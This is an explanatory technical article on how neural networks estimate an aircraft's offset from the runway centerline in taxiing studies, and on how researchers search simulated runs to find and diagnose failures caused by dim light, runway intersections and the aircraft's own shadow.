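# Vision-based perception failures in neural networks for aircraft taxiing

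## How a neural network steers an aircraft along the centerline

Taxiing is the movement of an aircraft on the ground under its own power. Airports paint a line down the middle of runways and taxiways, and pilots steer along it by sight. Several research groups have built experimental systems that do this task, called centerline tracking, using camera images. A neural network (a program whose behavior comes from training on example images rather than from hand-written rules) estimates where the aircraft is relative to the line, and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

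The cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline, in meters, and the heading error (HE) is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. The controller receives only the network's estimates of these two values. Shadows, low light, cloud, runway intersections and stray markings can make the estimates wrong even when the aircraft is on the centerline and pointing straight along it.

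### The loop, one image at a time

The best-known system of this kind is TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes its control loop, and other groups have built close variants. A forward-facing camera on the right wing photographs the pavement. The picture goes into a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so responds to edges and stripes wherever they lie. The network estimates the CTE and HE, and a hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. As the aircraft rolls forward, its position and direction change, and the camera takes the next picture from the new spot.

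X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, renders the pictures in most of the published studies, and in Fremont and colleagues' experiments it simulates the aircraft's motion too. Other groups replace the motion with two short equations. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use these:

new CTE = CTE + v · Δt · sin(HE)

new HE = HE + (v / L) · Δt · tan(φ)

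Here v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), Δt is a time step of 0.05 s, and φ is the steering angle. An aircraft that points away from the line drifts away from it, by the first equation, and steering changes where it points, by the second. The controller sets the steering angle with one line of arithmetic:

φ = −0.74 · (estimated CTE) − 0.44 · (estimated HE)

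Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction grows in proportion to the error. The minus signs mean the correction turns the aircraft back toward the line. The HE term damps the motion. With the CTE term alone, the aircraft would still be pointing across the line on reaching it, and would overshoot to the other side. Cai and colleagues run the controller once a second, so each picture fixes the steering for 20 motion steps, or about 5 m of pavement.

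### TaxiNet and the other networks that do its job

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a program of DARPA (the US military's research agency) on how to show that systems with learned components are safe. Outside researchers got unusually good access to it. Boeing gave a team at Berkeley a trained copy but withheld which images it was trained on, so that the team would have to find the gaps itself. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used 11,108 images shared by an industry partner.

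TaxiNet is popular partly because of this access, and probably also because its task comes from industry but is still small enough to study. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position, the simulator supplies the true value of both for every image, and anyone with a copy of X-Plane can render more images.

A color picture of 360 × 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and tools that prove mathematical properties of a network work poorly on inputs of that size. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) got around this by shrinking the picture. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resized the rest to 128 × 256 pixels in grayscale, divided it into 128 square boxes, and kept one number per box, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Then they shifted all the values so that the average brightness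 was always 0.5. The result is an 8 × 16 image, from which a network with only 32 internal units can estimate crosstrack error (CTE) and heading error (HE).

That tiny network does well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations between 9 am and 3 pm under four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m from the centerline and pointing up to 20 degrees away from its direction. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centerline and never more than about 1 m away.

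Later work has kept the 8 × 16 format. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still use the taxiing task as a benchmark, with a network called TinyTaxiNet, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Other groups have stayed with full-size images. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) feed a convolutional network the whole 360 × 200 color image in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. So do Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. Their system came from an industrial partner and has a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

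| Network | Input image | Structure | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's TaxiNet, in Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 × 200, color | 24 layers, five of them convolutional | Simplified controller with discrete steps |
| Berkeley's copies of TaxiNet, in Fremont and colleagues | Right-wing camera image | TaxiNet, trained again at Berkeley | Hand-written controller |
| Industrial network in Asaadi and colleagues | 360 × 200, color | About 100 layers, over two million adjustable numbers | PID controller |
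| Network in Chakraborty and Bansal | 360 × 200, color | Convolutional | Turn rate = tan(−0.74·CTE − 0.44·HE) |
| Stanford's first small network, in Julian and colleagues | 8 × 16, grayscale | One convolutional layer, two fully connected layers | Rudder = 0.015·CTE + 0.008·HE |
| TinyTaxiNet, in Akinwande and colleagues; the same benchmark in Cai and colleagues | 8 × 16, grayscale | Fully connected layers only | Steering angle = −0.74·CTE − 0.44·HE |

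Papers call several of these networks "TaxiNet", but findings about one may not apply to another. The networks learned from different images, and a failure that comes from a gap in one training set need not exist in another. They also differ in preprocessing. Julian and colleagues fix the average brightness at 0.5, so a problem with dim pictures in Boeing's full-color network is little evidence of one in theirs. Even a copy of the same network needs its own tests. After their first round of experiments, the Berkeley researchers learned Boeing's training settings, trained a version locally and repeated everything, in case small differences between the two sites had affected the outcome. The results agreed qualitatively, but the published figures are for the Berkeley copy, not the network that Boeing sent.

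### How far off the line counts as a failure

The definition of failure also varies between studies. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. In most of the academic work, the aircraft fails only if it leaves the pavement.

| Limit | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m from the centerline | Boeing's tracking requirement | Fremont and colleagues |
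| 2 m from the centerline | Largest acceptable offset for the aircraft type, from interviews with professional pilots | Asaadi and colleagues |
| 8 m from the centerline | Leaving a taxiway | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
| 35 degrees of heading error | Too sharp an angle to maneuver back from | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
| 10 m from the centerline | Leaving the runway | Chakraborty and Bansal; Julian and colleagues; Cai and colleagues; Akinwande and colleagues |

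Asaadi and colleagues treat a breach of the 2 m offset as a reliability failure, meaning that the system has not done its job well enough, and running off the side of the pavement as a safety failure. An aircraft close to the centerline is less likely to leave the runway, but the failure rate for one limit cannot be used as the failure rate for the other.

### A faultless controller and a biased estimate

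The control law lets us calculate exactly what a wrong estimate does, but the units need checking first because published versions differ in how they measure heading. Chakraborty and Bansal measure HE in degrees and write the turn rate as tan(−0.74·CTE − 0.44·HE). This agrees with Cai and colleagues' equations, in which v / L is 5 / 5, or 1. Akinwande and colleagues use the same two gains but list the heading in radians.

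Only degrees give sensible steering. An aircraft 10 m from the centerline and parallel to it gets a steering command of 7.4, which is a gentle turn in degrees but more than a full rotation of the wheel in radians. The 2026 paper's use of radians may be just a matter of notation, but anyone who reimplements the benchmark from its appendix should convert to degrees first.

If the network's CTE estimate is always 2 m too high and everything else works perfectly, an aircraft that starts on the centerline gets an estimate of 2 m. The controller steers to correct this nonexistent offset until the estimate reaches zero. By then the aircraft is 2 m off on the other side, and it stays there. With Cai and colleagues' speed and timing, the aircraft passes the 1.5 m limit after about nine seconds.

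A bias in HE has a less obvious effect, because it also ends up as a sideways offset. Suppose the HE estimate is always 3 degrees too high. The aircraft can settle only when it is running parallel to the line (otherwise its CTE would keep changing) and the steering angle is zero. Parallel to the line, the true HE is 0 and the estimate is 3. Setting the steering angle to zero gives

0.74 · CTE + 0.44 · 3 = 0, so CTE = −1.32 / 0.74 ≈ −1.8 m.

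The aircraft runs parallel to the centerline, 1.8 m to one side of it. In general each degree of constant HE bias costs about 0.59 m:

settled CTE = −(CTE bias + 0.59 · HE bias)

If HE were in radians, the 3-degree bias would move the aircraft only about 3 cm, so the conclusion depends on the units.

Either bias violates Boeing's requirement even though the controller works correctly. A more sophisticated controller would not necessarily help. The integral term of a PID controller removes a persistent offset by accumulating it over time, but with a CTE bias the estimated offset is already zero, so there is nothing to accumulate.

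The formula also shows why the CTE and HE estimates need to be judged together. A CTE bias of 1 m and an HE bias of 1 degree would each be tolerable alone, but in the same direction they put the aircraft 1.59 m off the line. Biases of 2 m and 3 degrees in opposite directions nearly cancel, so the aircraft tracks the line very well, only 0.2 m off, even though both estimates are badly wrong on every image.

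Whether an error counts as a failure also depends on the limit. With the 3-degree bias alone, the aircraft fails Boeing's 1.5 m requirement but meets the 2 m limit in Asaadi and colleagues' study, and it stays far from the edge of the pavement.

### Wrong on an image, or wrong as a system

A wrong estimate on one image is a component error, while a system-level failure occurs when the moving aircraft violates the requirement. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that many component errors never lead to system-level failures. They give the example of a vision error that makes no difference to a stationary robot but could be catastrophic for a fast drone.

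The taxiing equations support this. A 2 m error in CTE breaks the requirement when it persists, but has little effect when it occurs on only one image. If the aircraft is on the line and every later estimate is correct, the steering is off by about 1.5 degrees for one second. The aircraft drifts to roughly 0.23 m from the line over the next few seconds and then returns.

The effect of an error also depends on the aircraft's position and heading. With correct estimates, an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centerline and points 10 degrees outward reaches about 9.4 m and turns back before leaving the runway. But if the network outputs zero for both CTE and HE on the first image, the controller does not steer for that second, and the aircraft reaches about 10.2 m, which is off the runway. If the aircraft starts on the centerline and points along it, an error of the same size (9 m and 10 degrees)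 moves it about 1.7 m to the side before it recovers. That violates the 1.5 m requirement but leaves more than 8 m of pavement.

For this reason the usual way of scoring a network says little about safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues report mean absolute errors of 1.185 m in CTE and 7.86 degrees in HE for Boeing's network, that is, the average size of the error with its sign removed. If the whole HE error were a constant bias, the control law above would put the aircraft 4.7 m off the line. If instead the errors scattered evenly to both sides from one image to the next, they would largely cancel. The average is the same in both cases. (Păsăreanu and colleagues use a different controller, so the 4.7 m only gives a sense of scale.)

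When a simulated aircraft leaves the centerline, the cause may be the network, the controller, or a starting position that was too difficult. To find out which, Fremont and colleagues reran the failed simulations with the true cross-track error and heading error in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

### What the task leaves out

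In most of these studies, the aircraft follows a straight runway centerline, often that of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The speed is usually a constant 5 m/s and the runs are short: 30 seconds for Fremont and colleagues, 16 seconds for Akinwande and colleagues, and at most 200 m for Julian and colleagues. The runs include no turns onto a taxiway and no signs to read, and they don't test whether the aircraft stops at a hold line, the marking it may not cross without permission from air traffic control. They also include no other traffic, and Asaadi and colleagues explicitly set obstacles aside as a separate safety property. *A software architecture for autonomous taxiing of aircraft*, by Zhang, Poupart-Lafarge and colleagues, addresses the larger problem of a fully self-taxiing aircraft and divides it among several modules so that engineers can verify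 each one separately.

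## Stating the requirement and searching for failures in a simulator

Even this narrow task has too many situations to test one by one, because the aircraft can start anywhere along the runway, at any hour of daylight and in any weather. Falsification is a search through simulated runs for conditions in which the system violates its requirement. A run that violates the requirement is called a counterexample. Finding one proves that the simulated system can fail, but finding none doesn't prove that it can't, because the search may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

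Fremont and colleagues ran a full campaign of this kind on Boeing's TaxiNet, using VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. The user supplies a simulator containing the system, a description of the conditions to try, and a requirement (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). VerifAI then picks a set of conditions, runs the simulation, scores the run against the requirement, and stores the conditions and score in a table. Some of its search methods also use the scores to decide what to try next. VerifAI doesn't need access to the inside of the network.

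### The requirement as a formula

The requirement "stay within 1.5 m of the centerline" does not specify when the limit starts to apply or whether a brief excursion counts as a violation, and a program needs both details to score thousands of runs. Fremont and colleagues specified both by writing the requirement in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a notation for statements about what is true at which times. They used □, which means "at every moment from now on", and ◇[0,10], which means "at some moment within the next 10 seconds".

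strict requirement: □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

weaker requirement: ◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE here has to mean the absolute offset, because with a signed CTE, an aircraft 5 m off on the negative side would meet the requirement.

The strict formula is Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line at all times. It works for an aircraft that starts on the line. Fremont and colleagues wanted more varied tests, so they let the aircraft start up to 8 m to the side, but a run that starts more than 1.5 m away violates the strict formula immediately. Under the weaker formula, the aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and must then stay there until the simulation ends.

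A requirement like this is only useful if a system with perfect vision could meet it from every starting position. Otherwise, most of the failures the search finds will be ones that perfect vision could not have prevented. Fremont and colleagues chose their starting ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the line in time. Their reruns of the failed runs with the true CTE and HE confirmed this for those runs.

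Anyone who uses the same ranges with a different controller should repeat this check. With the equations and steering gains that Cai and colleagues use, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the line and points 30 degrees away from it is still about 2.8 m from the line after 10 seconds, even if every estimate is exact. The search would report a counterexample that the network did not cause.

### Scoring a run

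A true-or-false verdict is the same for a run that strayed to 1.6 m and one that ended in the grass. VerifAI therefore also computes a robustness value, which measures by how much the run met the requirement (positive) or violated it (negative). Zero is the borderline case.

For the strict formula the calculation is short. At each moment, subtract the aircraft's distance from the line from 1.5 to get the margin. The robustness value is the smallest margin in the run. (The longer online version of the paper leaves out the minus sign in its description, which would make failed runs positive; the version that Fremont and colleagues published at a conference has it right.)

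The weaker formula takes one more step to evaluate. Each moment in the first 10 seconds is assigned the smallest margin from then until the end of the run, and the robustness value is the largest of these minimums. The minimum corresponds to "at every moment" and the maximum to "at some moment". *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still calls this min/max definition standard.

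Here are two invented runs, with one reading every 5 seconds. A real monitor would take readings far more often.

| Time (s) | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: margin (m) | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −4.5 | 6.0 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | −1.3 | 2.8 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | +0.4 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| 15 | 0.6 | +0.9 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.2 | +0.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
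| 30 | 0.7 | +0.8 | 0.7 | +0.8 |

Under the strict formula both runs score −4.5, because both start 6 m from the line. The strict formula can't tell them apart.

Under the weaker formula, run A's smallest margin is −4.5 counting from 0 seconds, −1.3 from 5 seconds and +0.3 from 10 seconds. The largest is +0.3, so run A meets the requirement with 0.3 m to spare. For run B, the three values are −4.5, −2.0 and −2.0. The largest is −2.0, so run B is a counterexample, even though the aircraft finished 0.7 m from the line.

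The best result always comes from counting from 10 seconds. Counting from a later moment only drops readings, and dropping readings can't make the smallest margin any smaller. So the weaker requirement comes down to something simpler than it looks:

robustness value = 1.5 − (largest distance from the line between 10 seconds and the end)

Under the weaker formula, an aircraft could roll off the pavement after 4 seconds, come back by 10 seconds and still score well. This is a good reason to separately count runs that leave the runway, as Fremont and colleagues did. The length of an excursion doesn't affect the score either, so one second at 2 m and 20 seconds at 2 m both score −0.5.

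### Choosing the conditions to vary

VerifAI searches for failures by varying what Dreossi and colleagues call semantic features, which are properties of the scene such as the position of an object or the time of day. The simulator turns each choice of features into images, so every counterexample is a situation that someone can describe and that could plausibly occur at an airport. Another way to look for failures is to change an image's pixels directly, but most such changes produce a picture that no camera would take.

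Fremont and colleagues varied six features: the aircraft's sideways distance from the line, its distance along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. VerifAI sends the six values to a small program inside X-Plane. That program sets up the scene, lets TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds and sends back the data needed to score the run.

The search could originally also change the position and appearance of a tire mark that a custom plugin drew on the runway. The mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet in experiments, so the team removed it to keep things simple.

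That result doesn't apply to all rubber marks on all runways. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, tested a taxiing network trained on images from several X-Plane simulations. Near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centerline. The network's estimates were wrong there, and the aircraft left the runway in many runs. This test was quite different from superimposing a single mark, because the rubber hid a long stretch of the line, and the training may have differed too. A feature dropped after tests on one network should probably be restored when the network changes.

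### A program that puts probabilities on the conditions

The six ranges don't determine how often each value should come up. Fremont and colleagues specified this in Scenic, a programming language in which a program describes a probability distribution over scenes and each run draws one scene from it. Torfah and colleagues print a slightly updated version of the taxiing program, which is 16 lines long. The aircraft's position, for instance, is `Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000)`, which means up to 8 m to either side of the line and up to 2,000 m along the runway, with every value equally likely.

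| Condition | How the program draws it |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, every time equally likely |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs; otherwise 25% to 100%, every amount equally likely |
| Cloud type | In dry runs, any of six types from clear to stormy; in rainy runs, one of the three types that can bring rain |
| Distance to the side | Up to 8 m left or right |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
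| Heading | Up to 30 degrees left or right of the centerline's direction |

The program samples rain and cloud type together because they aren't independent. If it sampled them separately, with rain in a third of runs and all six cloud types equally likely, half of the rainy runs would have a cloud type that doesn't go with rain, such as a clear sky. That is one run in six, or nearly 700 out of 4,000. Investigating a failure in one of these runs would take time and reveal little about the real world.

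The minimum for rain was 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only from about that level upward. The table would have listed a run with 10% rain as rainy even though its images looked dry, which would have misled anyone later looking for the effect of rain.

The joint draw also changes how often each cloud type occurs. The three types that are drawn only in runs without rain each occur in 1/9 of all runs (2/3 × 1/6). The other three can also be drawn in rainy runs, so each occurs in 2/9 (2/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/3). Each type of heavily clouded sky is therefore twice as common in this campaign as a clear sky. Nothing in the paper suggests that this reflects the weather at the airport.

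### Random, Halton or cross-entropy

Once the conditions have ranges and probabilities, a sampler selects the next combination to simulate. VerifAI has several samplers. Random and Halton sampling don't use the results of earlier runs, but cross-entropy sampling does.

Random sampling draws every run independently from the Scenic program. It can waste runs because some draws land close together and leave gaps elsewhere. Its big advantage is that the share of failed runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under that program, with a calculable sampling error. It also works well when failures are common. If nearly half of all runs fail, it finds its first counterexample in about two runs on average. The average rises to 10,000 runs if only one in 10,000 fails, which is about 83 hours of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds per run.

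Halton sampling spreads the runs evenly without using randomness. It writes the run number in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after the binary point. Runs 1 to 5 give 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. For a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, those are noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm, so each new run lands in one of the larger remaining gaps. Each additional condition uses a different prime number as its base, so that the conditions don't all vary together.

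The star discrepancy measures how evenly points cover the search space. Each box that starts at a fixed corner of the space contains some share of the points and fills some share of the space. The star discrepancy is the largest difference between these two shares over all such boxes. In an example from Dang (2018), 100 Halton points have a star discrepancy of 0.05, and 100 points from a standard random number generator have a star discrepancy of 0.1.

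That makes Halton sampling a good choice for measuring how performance changes across a range when only a few runs are practical. Fremont and colleagues used it in a follow-up test that varied only the time of day. Because the runs are not independent draws, the usual error formula for a failure rate doesn't apply.

Cross-entropy sampling gradually shifts simulation runs toward failures. In outline, it starts with a distribution, such as equal probability for each 200 m stretch of runway. After some runs, it raises the probability of the stretches where runs scored badly and lowers the others, then draws new runs from the changed distribution and repeats. The robustness value is useful here because a run that passed with 0.1 m to spare suggests a better place to look than one that passed with 1.4 m to spare, and a true-or-false verdict would treat the two alike.

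Cross-entropy sampling is most useful when failures are rare or when a tester wants many examples of one kind of failure. Fremont and colleagues later used it to run about 1,200 simulations on a retrained network, and the samples converged on the parts of the runway where that network performed worst.

Dreossi and colleagues note that samplers that learn from feedback are efficient at generating similar counterexamples, while those without feedback give more diverse ones. A search that learns from feedback and has found failures on one stretch of runway may therefore never find a second problem that occurs at dawn. The first few runs can also have too much influence on where the search goes. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* documentation describes a later "multi-armed bandit" sampler intended to reduce this sensitivity. It divides its runs between regions that have already produced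 failures and regions it has barely tried.

The share of failures among cross-entropy runs does not measure how often the system fails. If 90% of the last hundred runs fail, the search has found a region where failures are common, but this does not show how often an aircraft would be in that region.

| Sampler | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating a failure rate under stated conditions | Slow when failures are rare |
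| Halton | Covering a range evenly with few runs | No simple error estimate for the rate |
| Cross-entropy | Finding rare failures, or many of one kind | Can overlook other kinds; gives no usable rate |

Scenic was originally incompatible with cross-entropy sampling, because a Scenic program fixed its probabilities in advance and cross-entropy sampling has to change them during the search. Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that an external sampler can choose some values while Scenic draws the rest. A user can now keep the weather random, for example, and use cross-entropy sampling to search for positions that cause failures. A user who already suspects where a failure lies can write that suspicion into the program as the starting distribution, so that the search finds the failure sooner.

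### What a pass rate of 55.2% means

Fremont and colleagues first searched by random sampling, simulating over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, or more than 33 hours of taxiing. TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in 55.2% of the runs. The other 44.8% were counterexamples, and in about a fifth of those (9.1% of all runs) the aircraft left the runway entirely.

Ten random runs would have had a more than 99% chance of containing at least one counterexample, so the campaign didn't need a clever search to find one. The other runs provided enough data to see that the failures cluster in dim early mornings, at certain combinations of cloud and hour, and at a runway intersection.

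Because the team ran 4,000 independent simulations, repeating the campaign with the same Scenic program would have given nearly the same rates. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.5 percentage points for the pass rate and ±0.9 points for the rate of leaving the runway.

A different Scenic program might have produced very different results. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often the program draws that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network fails in 60% of runs under a clear sky and in 43% of all others. Under the program above, where one run in nine has a clear sky, it fails in about 45% of runs. At a desert airport where seven runs in ten have a clear sky, the same network fails in about 55%.

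The real data contain a more extreme case, in which almost all of TaxiNet's late-morning runs met the requirement. A team that tested only at that time of day would have found the system nearly faultless.

The program also starts the aircraft 7 m from the line as often as 1 m from it, and pointing 30 degrees away as often as straight ahead. An aircraft already tracking the line well would seldom be that far from it or turned that far away, so in this respect the test is harder than normal operation.

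In other respects it is easier, because the aircraft has 10 seconds in which its offset doesn't count and each run covers only a short piece of the runway. An aircraft taxiing the full length would pass through every difficult stretch, but most simulated runs never come near the worst one. So 9.1% is a rate per 30-second run under this program, not a rate per taxi, per hour or per flight.

For the same reason, the 55.2% can't be compared with the much better results of Julian and colleagues, who tested their tiny network only in the brighter hours and from easier starting positions. We can't tell from the two sets of figures whether their network is better than TaxiNet or their test was easier.

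The rate is much more useful for comparing two networks under the same program, since both are tested under the same mix of conditions. The limit must also be the same. Torfah and colleagues reused the Scenic program for 500 simulations but set the limit at 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m.

### Search tools since 2020

The tools from the 2020 campaign are still available. Scenic's documentation lists an interface to X-Plane and points to examples that come with VerifAI. But recent development around these tools mostly concerns cars. For example, *ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark that uses Scenic to generate driving scenarios.

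Newer search methods have been tested on other machines. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a language model as the search method, and one of its test cases is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car always starts at rest, and the model searches for a 50-second pattern of throttle and brake inputs that makes the car violate the requirement.

In the taxiing campaign, the search set only the starting conditions, so it never tested changes in the middle of a run, such as rain that starts after 15 seconds. Methods that search over time could cover such changes. A common simplification is to choose values at a few evenly spaced moments and interpolate linearly between them. The amount of rain would then take perhaps four or five numbers to describe instead of one, and random sampling would cover the larger search space more thinly.

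Recent work on taxiing has mostly tried to prove that no failure exists within a simplified model of the system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applies this approach to TaxiNet. To make the problem small enough to verify, it sorts cross-track error into five bands and heading error into three, giving 15 states plus one error state for anything beyond 8 m or 35 degrees.

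The middle band for CTE runs from −1.6 m to 1.6 m. An aircraft 1.55 m from the line violates Boeing's requirement but falls in the same band as an aircraft exactly on the line. A proof that uses these bands can therefore show that the aircraft avoids the error state, but not that it stays within the 1.5 m limit. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a learned model that generates images. For taxiing, they measured only how closely the generated images match images from the simulator. They ran their verification procedure on a different task, emergency braking.

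## Tracing failures to clouds, shadows and runway intersections

The random search produced about 1,800 failed runs but did not explain them. To find out why they failed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each condition, looked at camera images from the times and places where the value dipped, and identified possible causes of the network's errors. They then tested one possible cause by changing only that factor in the simulator and running the aircraft again.

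That last step matters because a plot can't identify a cause by itself. The search chose the time of day at random, so if runs at 7 am do much worse than runs at 11 am, the hour makes the difference. But brightness, the color of the light, the height of the sun and the position of shadows all change with the hour, and the plot doesn't show which of them is responsible.

### Plotting the runs

VerifAI can group similar failures automatically, but the team didn't use this feature because six conditions are few enough to plot and inspect by eye.

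The time-of-day plot shows each run as a dot, with a line through the median of every half hour. Each of the 24 half hours between 6 am and 6 pm contains about 170 runs. Some runs failed even at the best times and places, partly because the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centerline. Those starts are equally likely at every hour, so they add scatter without making one half hour look worse than another.

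Time of day, cloud type and distance along the runway all had a large effect on tracking.

### Early morning and dim light

TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centerline in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. Their cloud data give this explanation some support, since tracking at 8 am was much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky.

They didn't test the explanation by changing the brightness alone, though, and early morning differs from noon in other ways. One test would be to brighten the early-morning images before the network reads them and change nothing else. If the aircraft then tracked the line, darkness would be the cause.

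There is newer evidence about Boeing's network in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, which splits an image set from Boeing into bright and dark pictures. The network put the heading error in the correct one of three bands for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Its mistakes on dark images also leaned heavily in one direction. These are the counts for images in which the aircraft was near the line and pointing roughly along it:

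| Network's estimate | Bright images | Dark images |
|---|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing along it (correct) | 964 | 499 |
| Near the line, turned to one side | 44 | 621 |
| Near the line, turned to the other side | 30 | 14 |

Errors that mostly fall on one side act like a constant heading bias, so they don't cancel as the aircraft rolls forward. This may be why TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, although the dark images in this set may not all come from that time of day.

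The same study used the counts to calculate the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 m from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. For an aircraft that almost always starts near the line and points along it, the worst-case probability over 40 time steps was 3.0% in bright light, 55.1% in the dark, and 32.3% if the light changed from bright to dark halfway through.

This evidence is still correlational. The dark images may differ from the bright ones in runway position or weather, and sorting existing images by brightness doesn't remove those differences. But two sets of results on versions of the same network agree, so dim light is the most likely explanation for the early-morning failures.

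### The intersection at 1,450 m

The starting distance made little difference along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, the median robustness value fell to around −30. Under the weaker requirement, a value of −30 means the aircraft was at some point 31.5 m from the centerline, far off the side of the runway.

The airport map shows a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 m. In the simulated images, the intersection obscures the centerline and edge markings of the runway the aircraft is following. Aircraft that start before the crossing also fail, because they roll into it. At 5 m/s, the usual speed in these studies, an aircraft that starts at 1,350 m reaches the crossing in 20 seconds.

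This stretch probably accounts for a large share of the most serious failures. It covers 7.5% of the possible starting positions, or about 300 of the 4,000 runs. The median for those runs is near −30, so at least half of them, or about 150, must have left the runway. That is roughly 40% of the 364 or so runs that left it anywhere. But the stretch accounts for at most 300 of the 1,800 runs that violated the 1.5 m requirement. Fixing the intersection first makes sense if the only goal is to keep the aircraft on the pavement, but fixing the early-morning failures would do more to meet the 1.5 m limit.

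The effect is too large to be due to chance, so the location matters. What the network gets wrong there is less certain. After looking at the images, Fremont and colleagues attributed the failures to the hidden markings. Torfah and colleagues found something similar on the stretch where rubber covered the centerline. But an aircraft that ends up 30 m to the side might instead have turned to follow markings on the crossing runway, in which case a visible line misled the network.

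Someone could distinguish between the two explanations in the simulator by adding the missing stretch of centerline, leaving the crossing runway unchanged, and rerunning the failed starts. If the aircraft then went straight across, the missing line was the cause. Chakraborty and Bansal ran a similar test on another runway marking, and the aircraft taxied successfully once they covered the marking with a patch. Fremont and colleagues report no such test for the intersection.

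### Clear skies in the afternoon

The effect of cloud was harder to explain, because it reversed during the day. TaxiNet did much worse under stratus cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am, but much worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. Its performance under a clear sky also varied irregularly with the time of day.

The team found the reversal because they drew a separate time-of-day curve for each of three cloud types. Plotting one condition at a time could easily have hidden it. A plot of cloud type alone combines the whole day, so the morning and afternoon effects partly cancel. A plot of time alone mixes the clear-sky runs, which were only one in nine, with all the others.

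These curves use less data than the overall one. About 440 runs had a clear sky, or roughly 18 for each half hour, all with different starting positions, so some of the irregularity could have been chance. Rain is another possible explanation, because it fell in half of the runs with cloud types that can bring it. Overcast and stratus are probably among those types, in which case comparing them with a clear sky also compares wet runs with dry ones.

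Fremont and colleagues focused on 2 to 3 pm. TaxiNet's poor tracking under a clear sky was surprising at that time because the runway was bright and easy to see. TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, so too much light couldn't be the problem.

A comparison of images from different times showed that the aircraft's own shadow comes into view shortly after noon and moves across the picture during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud. If it was disrupting the network's predictions, that would explain why tracking got worse in the afternoon, why cloud helped, and why performance changed from one time to the next.

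It would also mean that the failures depend on where the sun is relative to the aircraft, rather than on the time of day. A forward-facing camera sees the aircraft's shadow only when the sun is more or less behind the aircraft. If the aircraft taxied in the opposite direction on the same runway, the shadow would probably be in view in the morning. A rule against using the system on clear afternoons would give no protection on those mornings.

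### Switching off the shadows

To test the shadow explanation, Fremont and colleagues wrote a new Scenic program with no clouds and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They used Halton sampling to spread the runs over the day, and did the experiment once with shadows turned on in X-Plane and once with them turned off.

With shadows on, tracking fluctuated strongly during the afternoon. With shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared.

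This is much better evidence than the plots. At each time of day, the two experiments have the same sun, colors, starting position and network, and differ only in the shadows. Neither experiment had rain. The team also tested the idea on new runs rather than the ones that had led them to it.

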